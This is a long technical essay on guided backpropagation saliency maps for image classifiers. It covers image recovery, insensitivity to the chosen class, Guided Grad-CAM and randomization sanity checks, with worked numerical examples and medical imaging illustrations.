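Zheng and colleagues tested their weaker assumption on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Normally distributed weights and isotropic weights from a ring-shaped distribution produced maps that resembled the image about equally well. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 produced much less resemblance and distorted the colours. These weights are not isotropic, because their vectors point more often towards the corners of a cube. Zheng and colleagues count the result as a success over the older theory, which they read as predicting that normal weights do better than both alternatives. But the older theorem shows only that normal weights are sufficient, so it makes no prediction for other distributions.

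The size of the gap is also puzzling, because a filter's response to a patch is a sum of many random terms, so it is close to normally distributed even if the weights are uniform. Adebayo and colleagues repeated their randomization tests with uniform weights and reported identical results, though they measured how much the maps changed, not how closely the maps resembled the image.

For networks with several layers, Zheng and colleagues prove that resemblance between the backward signal and the activations in one layer helps the resemblance in the next. They reject the assumption that signal and activation are independent, which applying Theorem 1 layer by layer would require. Their second theorem compares two backward signals that arrive at a hidden layer, one proportional to the layer's activations and one random. If the filters are perpendicular and equally long, the first signal gives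 a map at least as close to the image as the second. For example, if two perpendicular filters of length 1 have activations of 3 and 1, adding them in the proportion 3 to 1 exactly rebuilds the part of the image that they respond to, while adding them in equal proportion gives a cosine of only 0.89 with that part. Once the backward signal resembles the activations in a high layer, the resemblance should therefore improve on the way down. Consistent with this, the resemblance to the image rose when they switched a random VGG-16 from the gradient rule to the guided rule one layer at a time, starting at the top.

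The theorem on recovery in one layer requires many more filters than inputs, but the other theorem assumes perpendicular filters, which cannot outnumber the inputs to each filter. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 inputs each, so its filters can be only approximately perpendicular. Zheng and colleagues reply that random filters with many inputs are nearly perpendicular anyway, and their measurements on the random VGG-16 support this.

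The conditions hold less well in the trained VGG-16. Its filters overlap more in direction and differ more in length, and its guided maps resemble the image less than those of the random network. To find out where the rest of the image is lost, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from the activations in the middle of the network. For a photograph of a bird, the resulting map recovered the branches but not the colours. They conclude that the lower layers discard colour and the higher layers discard background, leaving the edges of the bird. They argue that the maps therefore show the information a network uses. Nie and colleagues had found the same kind of recovery but called it unrelated to the decision.

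## Why the maps barely change with the class

Even if the recovered edges show information the network uses, as Zheng and colleagues argue, a map explains a decision only if it shows what favoured the chosen class over the others. Class sensitivity is how much a map changes when the user asks about a different class for the same image. Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and the radiologist requests one map for "pneumonia" and another for "no pneumonia". If both maps mark the same ribs and heart edge, they may still show what the network responded to, but they can't show why it chose one label over the other.

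Class sensitivity alone doesn't make a map a good explanation, because a method that drew different random dots for each class would be highly class-sensitive and explain nothing.

### What changes when the class changes

Switching to another class does not change the forward pass, so the same units are active and max-pooling picks the same positions. Only the backward signal changes, because it starts from the weights of the new class. The class can therefore affect the map only if this difference reaches the pixels.

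In a trained VGG-16, the maps barely change with the class because every unit of the first fully connected (dense) layer sends nearly the same picture down to the pixels, according to Nie and colleagues. A made-up example with two dense units and two pixels shows how much the differences between classes depend on the negative weights, which the backward ReLU removes. The first unit's picture is (10, 9), and the second's is (9, 10).

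| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two units | 3 and −2 | −2 and 3 |
| Sum with both signs | (12, 7) | (7, 12) |
| The same, rescaled | (1, 0.58) | (0.58, 1) |
| Sum with positive weights only | (30, 27) | (27, 30) |
| The same, rescaled | (1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) |

Most of the shared part cancels when the weights have both signs, but it dominates both maps when the negative weight is removed. VGG-16 has thousands of units in this layer, and the small differences between their pictures largely average out when a class combines many of them with positive weights.

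Strictly, guided maps don't add up in this way. Each backward ReLU further down acts on the combined signal from all the dense units, and removing negative values from a sum can give a different result from removing them from each part first. If one dense unit sends +3 to a convolutional unit and another sends −2, the combined signal is +1, but adding up two separately computed maps would count +3. The two calculations agree where the signals have the same sign. Nie and colleagues omit this step from their argument, and the omission is safe only if the signals from different dense units are nearly alike.

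Sixt and colleagues measured the loss of information more directly. They replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with two different sets of random numbers and compared the resulting signals at each layer below. They used 200 images and five random signals per image. With guided backpropagation, the two signals came to point in almost the same direction, reaching a cosine of at least 0.99. The same happened with every other method they analysed except DeepLIFT and a form of LRP that is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. DeepLIFT passes down differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

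A single backward ReLU already produces some of this agreement, as a short calculation not taken from the paper shows. Two long lists of independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 have a cosine similarity near 0. Replacing the negative numbers with zeros raises it to 1/π, or about 0.32, because all the remaining numbers are positive. Guided backpropagation repeats this step at every ReLU.

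### Experiments that swap the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much the maps depend on the class by keeping the forward-pass information fixed and changing only the start of the backward pass. They called one of their methods DeSaliNet, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) identifies as a reinvention of guided backpropagation. The classifier was AlexNet, a 2012 network with 1,000 classes, and the image showed a house. They started from the most active output unit, then from another unit picked at random, and then from a random non-negative mixture of all the units, which doesn't correspond to any class. The three pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started high in the network.

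This experiment also explains why the DeconvNet seemed to reveal what individual units respond to. Zeiler and Fergus searched for the images that activated a unit most strongly, then made pictures from those images. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such an image is already typical of what the unit responds to before the backward pass begins. If a unit responds to dog faces, its picture will contain a dog face even if the backward pass only redraws the photograph.

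Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to draw maps of a tabby cat photograph for the highest logit and for several logits picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly between logits, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. They then picked two random logits for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the Euclidean distance between the two maps. They describe the average distance as "much larger" for the gradient map than for the other two methods, both in the trained network and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the average distance was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation.

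The two papers disagree about the gradient map. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it, too, hardly depended on the chosen unit. The papers used different networks, but their different measures may explain more of the disagreement. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the pictures by eye and saw that the gradient map marked the main object whichever class they chose. Nie and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which compares maps pixel by pixel, so two noisy maps can be far apart even though both cover the same object. The distance alone therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the gradient map highlights the pixels that matter for a class.

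A second experiment by Mahendran and Vedaldi shows how well a map can find an object without depending on the class. They fed the maps for the highest logit into a program that separates an object from its background, and tested it on 4,276 images with known outlines. With AlexNet, the program classified 82.3% of pixels correctly using the guided maps and 82.8% using the gradient maps, against 79.0% using a fixed blob that ignored the image. Only 215 of the 445 object categories in the test were among those the classifier had learned, so for the rest the highest logit belonged to a wrong class. Finding the right object is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the classifier's label.

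Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the true class with the map for a random class, on 200 images for each network. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods whose backward signals converged, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The paper's text gives no separate value for guided backpropagation.

In a network with 1,000 classes, a random class almost always names something that isn't in the picture. A doctor would usually want to compare the chosen diagnosis with the next most likely one, and neither Nie and colleagues nor Sixt and colleagues tested such pairs systematically. But if the map for "tabby cat" hardly differs from the map for an unrelated object, it probably won't differ much from the map for a similar class either.

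### A new label for almost the same image

Another way to change the class is to alter the image very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Nie and colleagues did this to a photograph of a panda, changing its pixels in the direction that increased the classifier's error, and VGG-16 then labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps remained almost the same. A method that redraws the image would produce this result, since the image had hardly changed.

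This is a single photograph, and the paper reports no control with random noise of the same strength that leaves the label unchanged. If such noise also changed the gradient map, the change seen here could reflect the map's general instability as well as the new label. The result for guided backpropagation is easier to interpret. A user who saw only its two maps would not have noticed that the network gave a completely different answer.

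In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) present a similar result as a strength of their method, which they describe as robust to adversarial noise. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. Their maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the correct animals. But they kept the class fixed and changed the image, whereas Nie and colleagues let the explained class change with the prediction. A map for "cat" should still mark the cat if part of the network still responds to it, but the map for "airliner" is the one that would explain the mistake.

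### Networks without a stack of dense layers

The explanation for VGG-16 relies on its dense layers, which many later networks don't have. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps and computes the logits directly from these averages. Sixt and colleagues found the same two groups of methods in ResNet-50 as in VGG-16, and Nie and colleagues describe its maps as very similar to VGG-16's. So near-identical dense units can't be the whole explanation.

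In ResNet-50, the averaging step removes information. Sixt and colleagues note that it sends the same backward signal to every position in a given feature map of the last convolutional layer. If class c gives weight w to a feature map with 49 positions, each position receives w/49. The class determines which feature maps contribute, but it doesn't favour any part of the image. The differences between positions come from which units were active in the forward pass. The last layers also work on a grid of only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 filters can mix signals from most of the image.

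### Two objects in one picture

Sixt and colleagues suggest that class insensitivity went unnoticed for so long partly because popular test datasets, such as ImageNet, contain only one kind of object per image. If a picture shows only a dog, a map of the dog looks like a good explanation for the label "dog", so the fault is visible only in pictures that also contain other kinds of object.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat and found that the guided backpropagation maps for the two classes looked very similar. They then tested viewers with PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two categories of labelled objects. They showed 43 online workers maps made for one of the two categories and asked which category each map depicted. The maps covered 90 image-category pairs, and each received nine ratings.

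| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing between two categories would give 50%. If each of the 90 combinations counts as one independent observation, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result for guided backpropagation is compatible with guessing. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that the DeconvNet seems to separate classes better, although guided maps look more pleasing. This agrees with the slightly larger distances that Nie and colleagues measured for the DeconvNet.

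Guided maps can help viewers tell networks apart even when they contain little information about the class. In another study by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable, the average score with guided maps was 1.00.

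### When there are only two classes

Many medical classifiers choose between two labels, and for these the question needs restating. If z₁ is the logit for "pneumonia" and z₂ the logit for "no pneumonia", the softmax gives

probability of pneumonia = 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

In a two-class model, only the difference between the logits affects the prediction. Each standard training step changes the two sets of output weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the logits tend to become near opposites. If they are exact opposites (z₂ = −z₁), the gradient maps for the two labels differ only in sign, and taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, makes the maps identical. An unchanged map then does not indicate a fault in the gradient, because the same pixels push the decision toward one class or the other. Some models have only one output, so there is no second logit to explain.

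At the last ReLU, guided backpropagation instead uses separate sets of units for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because a unit with a positive signal for one has a negative signal for the other. In the three-pixel network, class A had the weights 1, 1, −3 and 1, and its guided map was (1, 0, −1). A class with the opposite weights keeps only filter 3 and gets a clearly different map, (0, 0, 3).

With many filters, the two maps may look alike despite this separation. In the random network from the image-recovery theorem, reversing the sign of every class weight leaves the weights' distribution unchanged, so both maps still approach the image, even though they are built from different filters. A trained two-class model could resemble either example, and none of the experiments above included such a model.

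Sixt and colleagues come closest to the medical case when they comment on a study that used LRP to explain the detection of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They consider class insensitivity less of a problem there because local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and, since it affects the whole brain, the scans contain no conflicting evidence. This may hold for Alzheimer's disease, but a chest X-ray can easily contain conflicting evidence, such as a shadow that suggests pneumonia beside features that suggest fluid from heart failure.

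### Guided Grad-CAM as a repair

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to combine the sharpness of guided backpropagation with a method that does respond to the class. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It takes the true derivative of the logit y for class c with respect to each feature map A^k and averages it over the Z positions of that map:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

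The average α_k measures how strongly feature map k raises or lowers the logit. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its average, adds up the results, and replaces negative sums with zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k).

The averages can be negative, so evidence against a class can cancel evidence for it before the final step. But the map is coarse. For VGG-16 it has 14×14 values, each corresponding to a block of 16×16 pixels in a standard image. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map to image size by smooth interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map.

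Consider an image with six pixels in a row, a cat on the left three and a dog on the right three. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps with one value for each half, (4, 2) and (2, 4). For "cat" the averages are 0.3 and −0.1, so the Grad-CAM map is

0.3·(4, 2) − 0.1·(2, 4) = (1, 0.2).

For "dog", the averages are −0.1 and 0.3, and the map is (0.2, 1). Suppose the guided map is the same for both classes. For simplicity, each coarse value applies to three pixels without interpolation.

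| | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, either class | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product, "cat" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM, "dog" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, "dog" | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The product is brighter on the correct animal, so the repair works at the level of regions. But the cat's three pixels have the ratio 9 : 2 : 6 in both products. The class changes the brightness of the whole region, while the pattern inside it still comes from guided backpropagation. If two classes rely on the same region, they have the same coarse map and so the same product. This could easily happen with two diseases that appear in the same part of a lung.

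This makes one claim for Guided Grad-CAM doubtful. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their map for "tiger cat" highlights the stripes, which matter for predicting that class. But stripes consist of edges, so a guided map would probably mark them whatever the class. Supporting the claim would require showing that the stripes fade in a Guided Grad-CAM map for another breed whose coarse map covers the same area.

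Another result from the paper suggests that the fine detail adds little. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the network's score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each map. The correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying the blurred Grad-CAM map by the guided map made it much sharper but raised the correlation by only 0.007. Covering patches is a coarse test, however, and could miss gains at single pixels.

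### Comparing a class with its rivals

Contrastive methods build the comparison between classes into the map, most simply by subtracting one map from another. Contrastive LRP, as Sixt and colleagues describe it, computes one LRP map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together. It scales each map so that its values add up to one, subtracts the second from the first, and removes negative values.

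Subtracting one map from another can only bring out differences that the maps contain. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, Sixt and colleagues scaled the LRP maps for the two animals to run from 0 to 1, subtracted the dog's map from the cat's, and found a total absolute difference of 0.000371. Stretching such a small difference to the full colour range would produce a picture that looks class-specific even though the underlying values are tiny. The same would apply to two nearly identical guided maps.

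Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the comparison earlier, at the last layer, where it subtracts the contributions through the class's negative weights from those through its positive weights. The backward signal therefore contains both signs. Sixt and colleagues confirm that this increases class sensitivity, but they expect the effect to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers, because the rule for the remaining layers stays the same. Selvaraju and colleagues compared an earlier version of this method with Grad-CAM in a test where a map had to point to an object if it was in the image and stay faint if it was absent. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases and the contrastive method in 60.30%.

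Grad-CAM can also show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the derivatives, so that the map marks regions whose removal would raise the network's confidence in the class. In a two-class model with exactly opposite logits, this is the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the other label. A radiologist could then compare the regions that favoured "pneumonia" in one map with those that counted against it in the other, though only as coarse blocks.

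A developer could also limit the guided rule to the convolutional layers and use the true gradient in the dense ones, which would keep the negative evidence in the layers closest to the decision. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tested this variant alongside the standard one. Sixt and colleagues examined a similar compromise for LRP, using a rule that keeps both signs in the dense layers and the usual rules in the layers below. In VGG-16, changes to the network did alter the maps, but mostly by making whole areas stronger or weaker, while the fine structure within each area stayed the same. In ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the compromise did not prevent the signals from converging.

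## What happens when the learned weights or labels are destroyed

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers is a harsher test of a saliency map than changing the class being explained. The weights hold everything a classifier learned from its training images, so a map that explains its decisions should change when they are replaced. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Their parameter randomization test compares a trained model's maps with those of the same model after some or all of its weights have been randomized. Their label randomization test compares the maps of a model trained on true labels with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

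Both tests check for an invariance, a change to the model or its training data that leaves the map the same. Every method has invariances, and many are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the gradient map. An invariance is a reason to reject a method only if it conflicts with the map's purpose. If a map would look the same had the network never been trained on scans, it doesn't help a radiologist understand why the network called a scan abnormal.

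The tests can rule a method out but can't show that it is good, because random dots would pass both. Researchers also disagree about how much a failure proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the tests.

### Two ways to replace the weights

In cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computed the map after each layer. They kept the earlier replacements in place, and continued until no learned weights remained. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

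In a cascade, the layers that keep their learned weights lie below the random ones. They compute the same values from the image as before, so the same units are active and only the backward signal from above changes. When a single early layer is randomized instead, every layer above it receives scrambled input, and the learned weights there act on patterns that never occurred in training.

The first step of a cascade randomizes the output weights, which closely resembles changing the class. The backward pass for a class starts from that class's output weights, and random weights amount to a class that the network never learned. Guided maps hardly change when the class changes, so they should hardly change at this step either. Later steps are more informative because they remove the learned weights of the layers that detect patterns.

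The main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions include the correct label for 93.9% of test images. The cascade went through it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, replacing the filter weights, constant terms and values that rescale signals between layers. The paper also used two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and one fully connected. Both were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, they were 99.2% and 98.7% accurate before the damage.

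### Scoring the change

Adebayo and colleagues used four scores to compare the maps from before and after the damage. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed on the pixel values and the other on their absolute values. Both rank the pixels in each map by these values and compare the two orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

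Rank correlation computed on absolute values ignores changes of sign. Suppose four pixels have the values 8, −6, 4 and −2 in the original map, and 8, 6, −4 and −2 after randomization. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2, because the second pixel moves from lowest to second highest and the third moves from second highest to lowest. A heat map of absolute values would look the same before and after randomization.

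SSIM compares the maps in windows 5 pixels wide and scores how closely the brightness, contrast and pattern inside each window agree. The fourth score uses histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map, not the network's derivative. It divides each map into cells of 16×16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps, so it mainly compares outlines. The paper used SSIM and the histograms only for ImageNet pictures, because the small images are too artificial for them.

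As a baseline, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four scores were close to zero, with an average SSIM of 0.00027, so a high score reflects more than chance. But the main suspicion about guided backpropagation is that its maps trace the photograph, and this baseline doesn't show how high two maps would score just because they trace the same one.

### What the 2018 version reported

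In the original version of the paper, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade moved down the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change in any network or dataset, "regardless of model degradation". Their maps also stayed almost the same when any single layer was randomized. The appendix adds a medical example, an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The guided maps from a trained Inception v4 network and from the same network with completely random weights were "virtually indistinguishable".

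Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies the average by the pixel values. Its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks had become random. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because multiplying a random derivative by a photograph gives values with random signs, but their size still follows the photograph. Guided backpropagation recovers the image through its active filters, without this multiplication.

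Which methods pass depends partly on the choice of score. On Inception v3, the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps stayed near the top of the range, as it did for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. Its SSIM is probably high because an enlarged Grad-CAM map is smooth, so a 5-pixel window contains hardly any pattern to compare. Using SSIM alone would have been unfair to Grad-CAM, and perhaps too harsh on guided backpropagation as well.

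A network with random weights still has its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work in which untrained convolutional networks removed noise from pictures and filled in missing parts. A saliency map that doesn't depend on the weights could still carry information about the architecture, but they would use such a map only where the architecture alone is enough for a useful explanation. Few clinical questions can be answered this way, since two hospitals could train networks with the same architecture to detect different diseases.

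### A bug in the guided maps

A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted manuscript looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one example, however, Grad-CAM was zero in a corner of the image where Guided Grad-CAM was not. The reviewer also asked whether guided backpropagation had been implemented correctly.

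The same arithmetic casts doubt on the published claim about Guided Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM map changed during the cascade, so if the guided map had stayed the same, the product of the two would have had to change.

Sixt and colleagues later ran the cascade and got different guided maps. They confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomized. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues released a revised paper with new guided backpropagation experiments and stated that the conclusions were unchanged. According to the correction they published with their code, guided backpropagation is not completely invariant, because the map stays the same when the higher layers are randomized but becomes distorted when the lower ones are.

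So the 2018 finding of no change is right for the higher layers but wrong for the lower ones. It should have looked doubtful even then, because Nie and colleagues had already found that the guided map of a random VGG-16 contains more of the photograph than the trained network's map does. The bone X-ray comparison calls for the same caution because it randomized all the weights, including those in the early layers. If it used the same code, the bug may have made the two maps look more alike than they should have.

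The paper's abstract calls some methods "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", which is too strong a claim for guided backpropagation. The correction does not affect the narrower conclusion that guided maps do not help with tasks that depend on what the higher layers learned. A doctor would most want these layers explained, because they turn detected patterns into a class.

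### Why the higher layers have so little influence

Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In VGG-16, the guided map stayed identical when they randomized the output layer. One group of methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers, while maps from the other methods changed. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50. Some LRP maps only reversed their signs when the output layer was randomized, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each original map with the inverted new one and kept the higher score. Without this step, a map that had only reversed its signs would have passed the test.

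A second paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), ran the cascade with random weights generated in a different way. It found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified responds to the randomization. It cites Sixt and colleagues for the failure of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so it supports that point less strongly than a new experiment would.

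The experiment in which Sixt and colleagues sent two random backward signals down the network shows where the influence of the higher layers disappears. They call their measure cosine similarity convergence. At each layer, they compute it from the two arriving signals a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖).

If the cosine reaches 1, the signals differ only in strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. In convolutional layers, they compute the cosine separately at every position. The last step to the pixels is less informative, because a colour image has only three values per position, and two lists of three numbers can easily point the same way. So they also examine the values at the first convolutional layer.

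This measure is relevant to the cascade because the random upper layers can affect the map only through the signal they send down. If every signal ends up pointing in the same direction, replacing the upper weights cannot change the map. Guided backpropagation's cosine of at least 0.99 allows small differences, but a viewer is unlikely to see them.

Sixt and colleagues' theorem about products of matrices without negative entries explains why the signals converge in the forms of LRP that pass down only positive contributions. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Two signals that start with nothing in common then change as follows.

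| | First signal | Second signal | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| After one layer | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| After two layers | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| After three layers | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Both approach the direction (1, 1). The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ. Whatever signal v arrives, the result is

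(cγᵀ)v = (γ · v)c,

a multiple of the same list c. The number γ · v can be negative, which explains the reversed signs. In the example, the signal (1, −2) becomes (0, −3), then (−3, −6) and (−12, −15), and so approaches (1, 1) with a minus sign. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, all signals pointed the same way up to the rounding precision of the computer.

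The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights and removes negative signals, and a small change to the example shows that it couldn't. Suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a − b, 2b − a), with both units active, and then sets negative values to zero. The signal (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) and then (2, 0), and after another layer (4, 0). The signal (0, 1) becomes (0, 2) and then (0, 4). The cosine between the two signals stays at 0 however many layers follow, so the guided rule doesn't make signals converge to the same direction in every network. The signals did converge in the networks that Sixt and colleagues tested, but this is an empirical result, probably explained by image recovery.

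Both failures involve the loss of negative evidence. Sixt and colleagues tested how much this evidence matters by altering DeepLIFT, the one modified method that had passed. When they stopped its positive and negative contributions from influencing each other, its signals converged as those of the other methods had.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies the cascade to gradients and LRP, describing the backward pass as a set of weighted paths through the network. Comparing the sets of paths instead of the finished maps separated trained networks from randomized ones even where the maps stayed similar. The paper doesn't report this for guided backpropagation, but it shows that two networks can produce similar maps by different calculations, a difference that a doctor can't see from the map alone.

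### The layers that shape the map

If the higher layers hardly matter, the learned part of the map must come from the lower layers. Nie and colleagues looked for its source in VGG-16, using the tabby cat photograph. In one series, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. In another, they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer.

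| Random part of VGG-16 | Guided map |
|---|---|
| Everything | The photograph in fine detail |
| Everything after the 11th convolutional layer | Almost the same as in the fully trained network |
| Only the 1st convolutional layer | Blurry |
| Only the 5th convolutional layer | Clean, with much of the background |
| Only the 11th convolutional layer | Clean, without the background |

In the second row, the last two convolutional layers and all three dense layers have random weights. The network can no longer classify anything, but its guided map hardly differs from that of a working classifier. Between the first row and the second, the map lost more of the photograph each time another group of convolutional layers received its trained weights.

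The first layer matters so much because every guided map is a sum of copies of that layer's filters. Trained filters have striped patterns that add up to sharp lines, while random filters add up to something closer to the patch itself, which is probably why the map in the third row is blurry.

This result comes from one photograph in one network, and Nie and colleagues judged the maps by eye. However, the corrected result for Inception v3 agrees with theirs, and so does the cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Together, the experiments indicate that a guided map depends strongly on the weights of the first convolutional layers, less on those of the middle ones, and hardly at all on those of the last convolutional and dense layers.

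Developers of medical imaging models often start from a network trained on everyday photographs and retrain only its last layers on scans. If these results carry over, the guided backpropagation map of a chest X-ray would look nearly the same before and after retraining, even though the network could not recognize pneumonia beforehand.

### The comparison with an edge detector

The first layers mainly respond to edges, which fits the earlier finding that guided maps are closer than other maps to the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues add that the methods closest to the edge detector also change least under the randomization tests. When they blanked out everything in an image except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps much like those of the full image. They warn of confirmation bias, because viewers already expect a bird classifier's map to highlight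 the bird's edges.

The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper questioned this comparison. One called the resemblance unsurprising, since neural networks process edges and shapes. Another pointed out that the maps are only somewhat similar to an edge detector's output, and that the remaining differences could come from the model. A third doubted that edges in a simple convolutional network's map are a fault, because such a network is more or less an edge detector itself.

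These objections are fair. If a classifier recognizes birds by their outlines, a faithful map should show outlines, so it will resemble an edge detector's output. This resemblance is evidence against guided backpropagation only when combined with the cascade, where the outlines remain after the network can no longer recognize birds. The differences that the second reviewer mentions do contain something learned, as the partly trained VGG-16 shows, but it comes from the filtering in the convolutional layers.

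### Shuffled labels

In the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained new networks until these gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels no longer had any connection to the pictures, the networks could reach that accuracy only by memorizing individual images, and their answers on new images were no better than guesses. The researchers then made maps of the same test images with these networks and with networks trained on the true labels. Unlike in the cascade, both networks in each comparison were fully trained. The tests used only the two small types of network, on digits and clothing.

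The gradient map changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM map broke up into more disconnected areas. The guided map also changed visibly, which is easy to overlook next to the reports of complete invariance. This change would be expected if the map depends on the early layers, because training on shuffled labels also produces different filters there.

The new map still looked plausible. For a handwritten 0, the guided map from the network trained on shuffled labels gave positive values to most of the digit, even though that network had learned nothing about what makes a 0. On a plain black background, only the digit has edges, so a map that redraws edges marks mostly the digit. Part of the similarity between the maps may also be legitimate. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the features that help a network memorize an image could be the same ones that help classify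 it.

Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example of the test. If an explanation stayed the same after someone had randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it evidently explained nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. Guided backpropagation doesn't quite fit this description, because its maps did change, and the experiment involved no scans. But the researchers could see the change only because they had the map from the properly trained network for comparison. A doctor normally sees one map from one network, and if that network had learned from random diagnoses, the doctor couldn't tell from a guided map that traced the outlines of the organs.

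## Whether failing the randomization tests condemns the method

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes from the randomization tests that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are essentially edge detectors. This goes further than the corrected results, in which guided maps stayed the same when the higher layers were randomized but changed when the lower ones were. Critics of the tests argue that even the original, narrower conclusion depends on which images were chosen, how the weights were randomized and how the maps were scored.

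### When the only object is also the right answer

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the tests. A handwritten digit on a black background is both the only thing in the picture and the thing the network has to recognize, so a trained network's map should highlight it. A random network's map may highlight it too, because the picture contains nothing else. Similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet may have the same problem, since the labelled object often sits alone in the centre of the photograph.

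They express this as a causal graph in which the task is a confounder, meaning a common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They therefore average the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over several possible tasks:

effect(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x).

Here S(x; M_t) is the map of image x from a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image.

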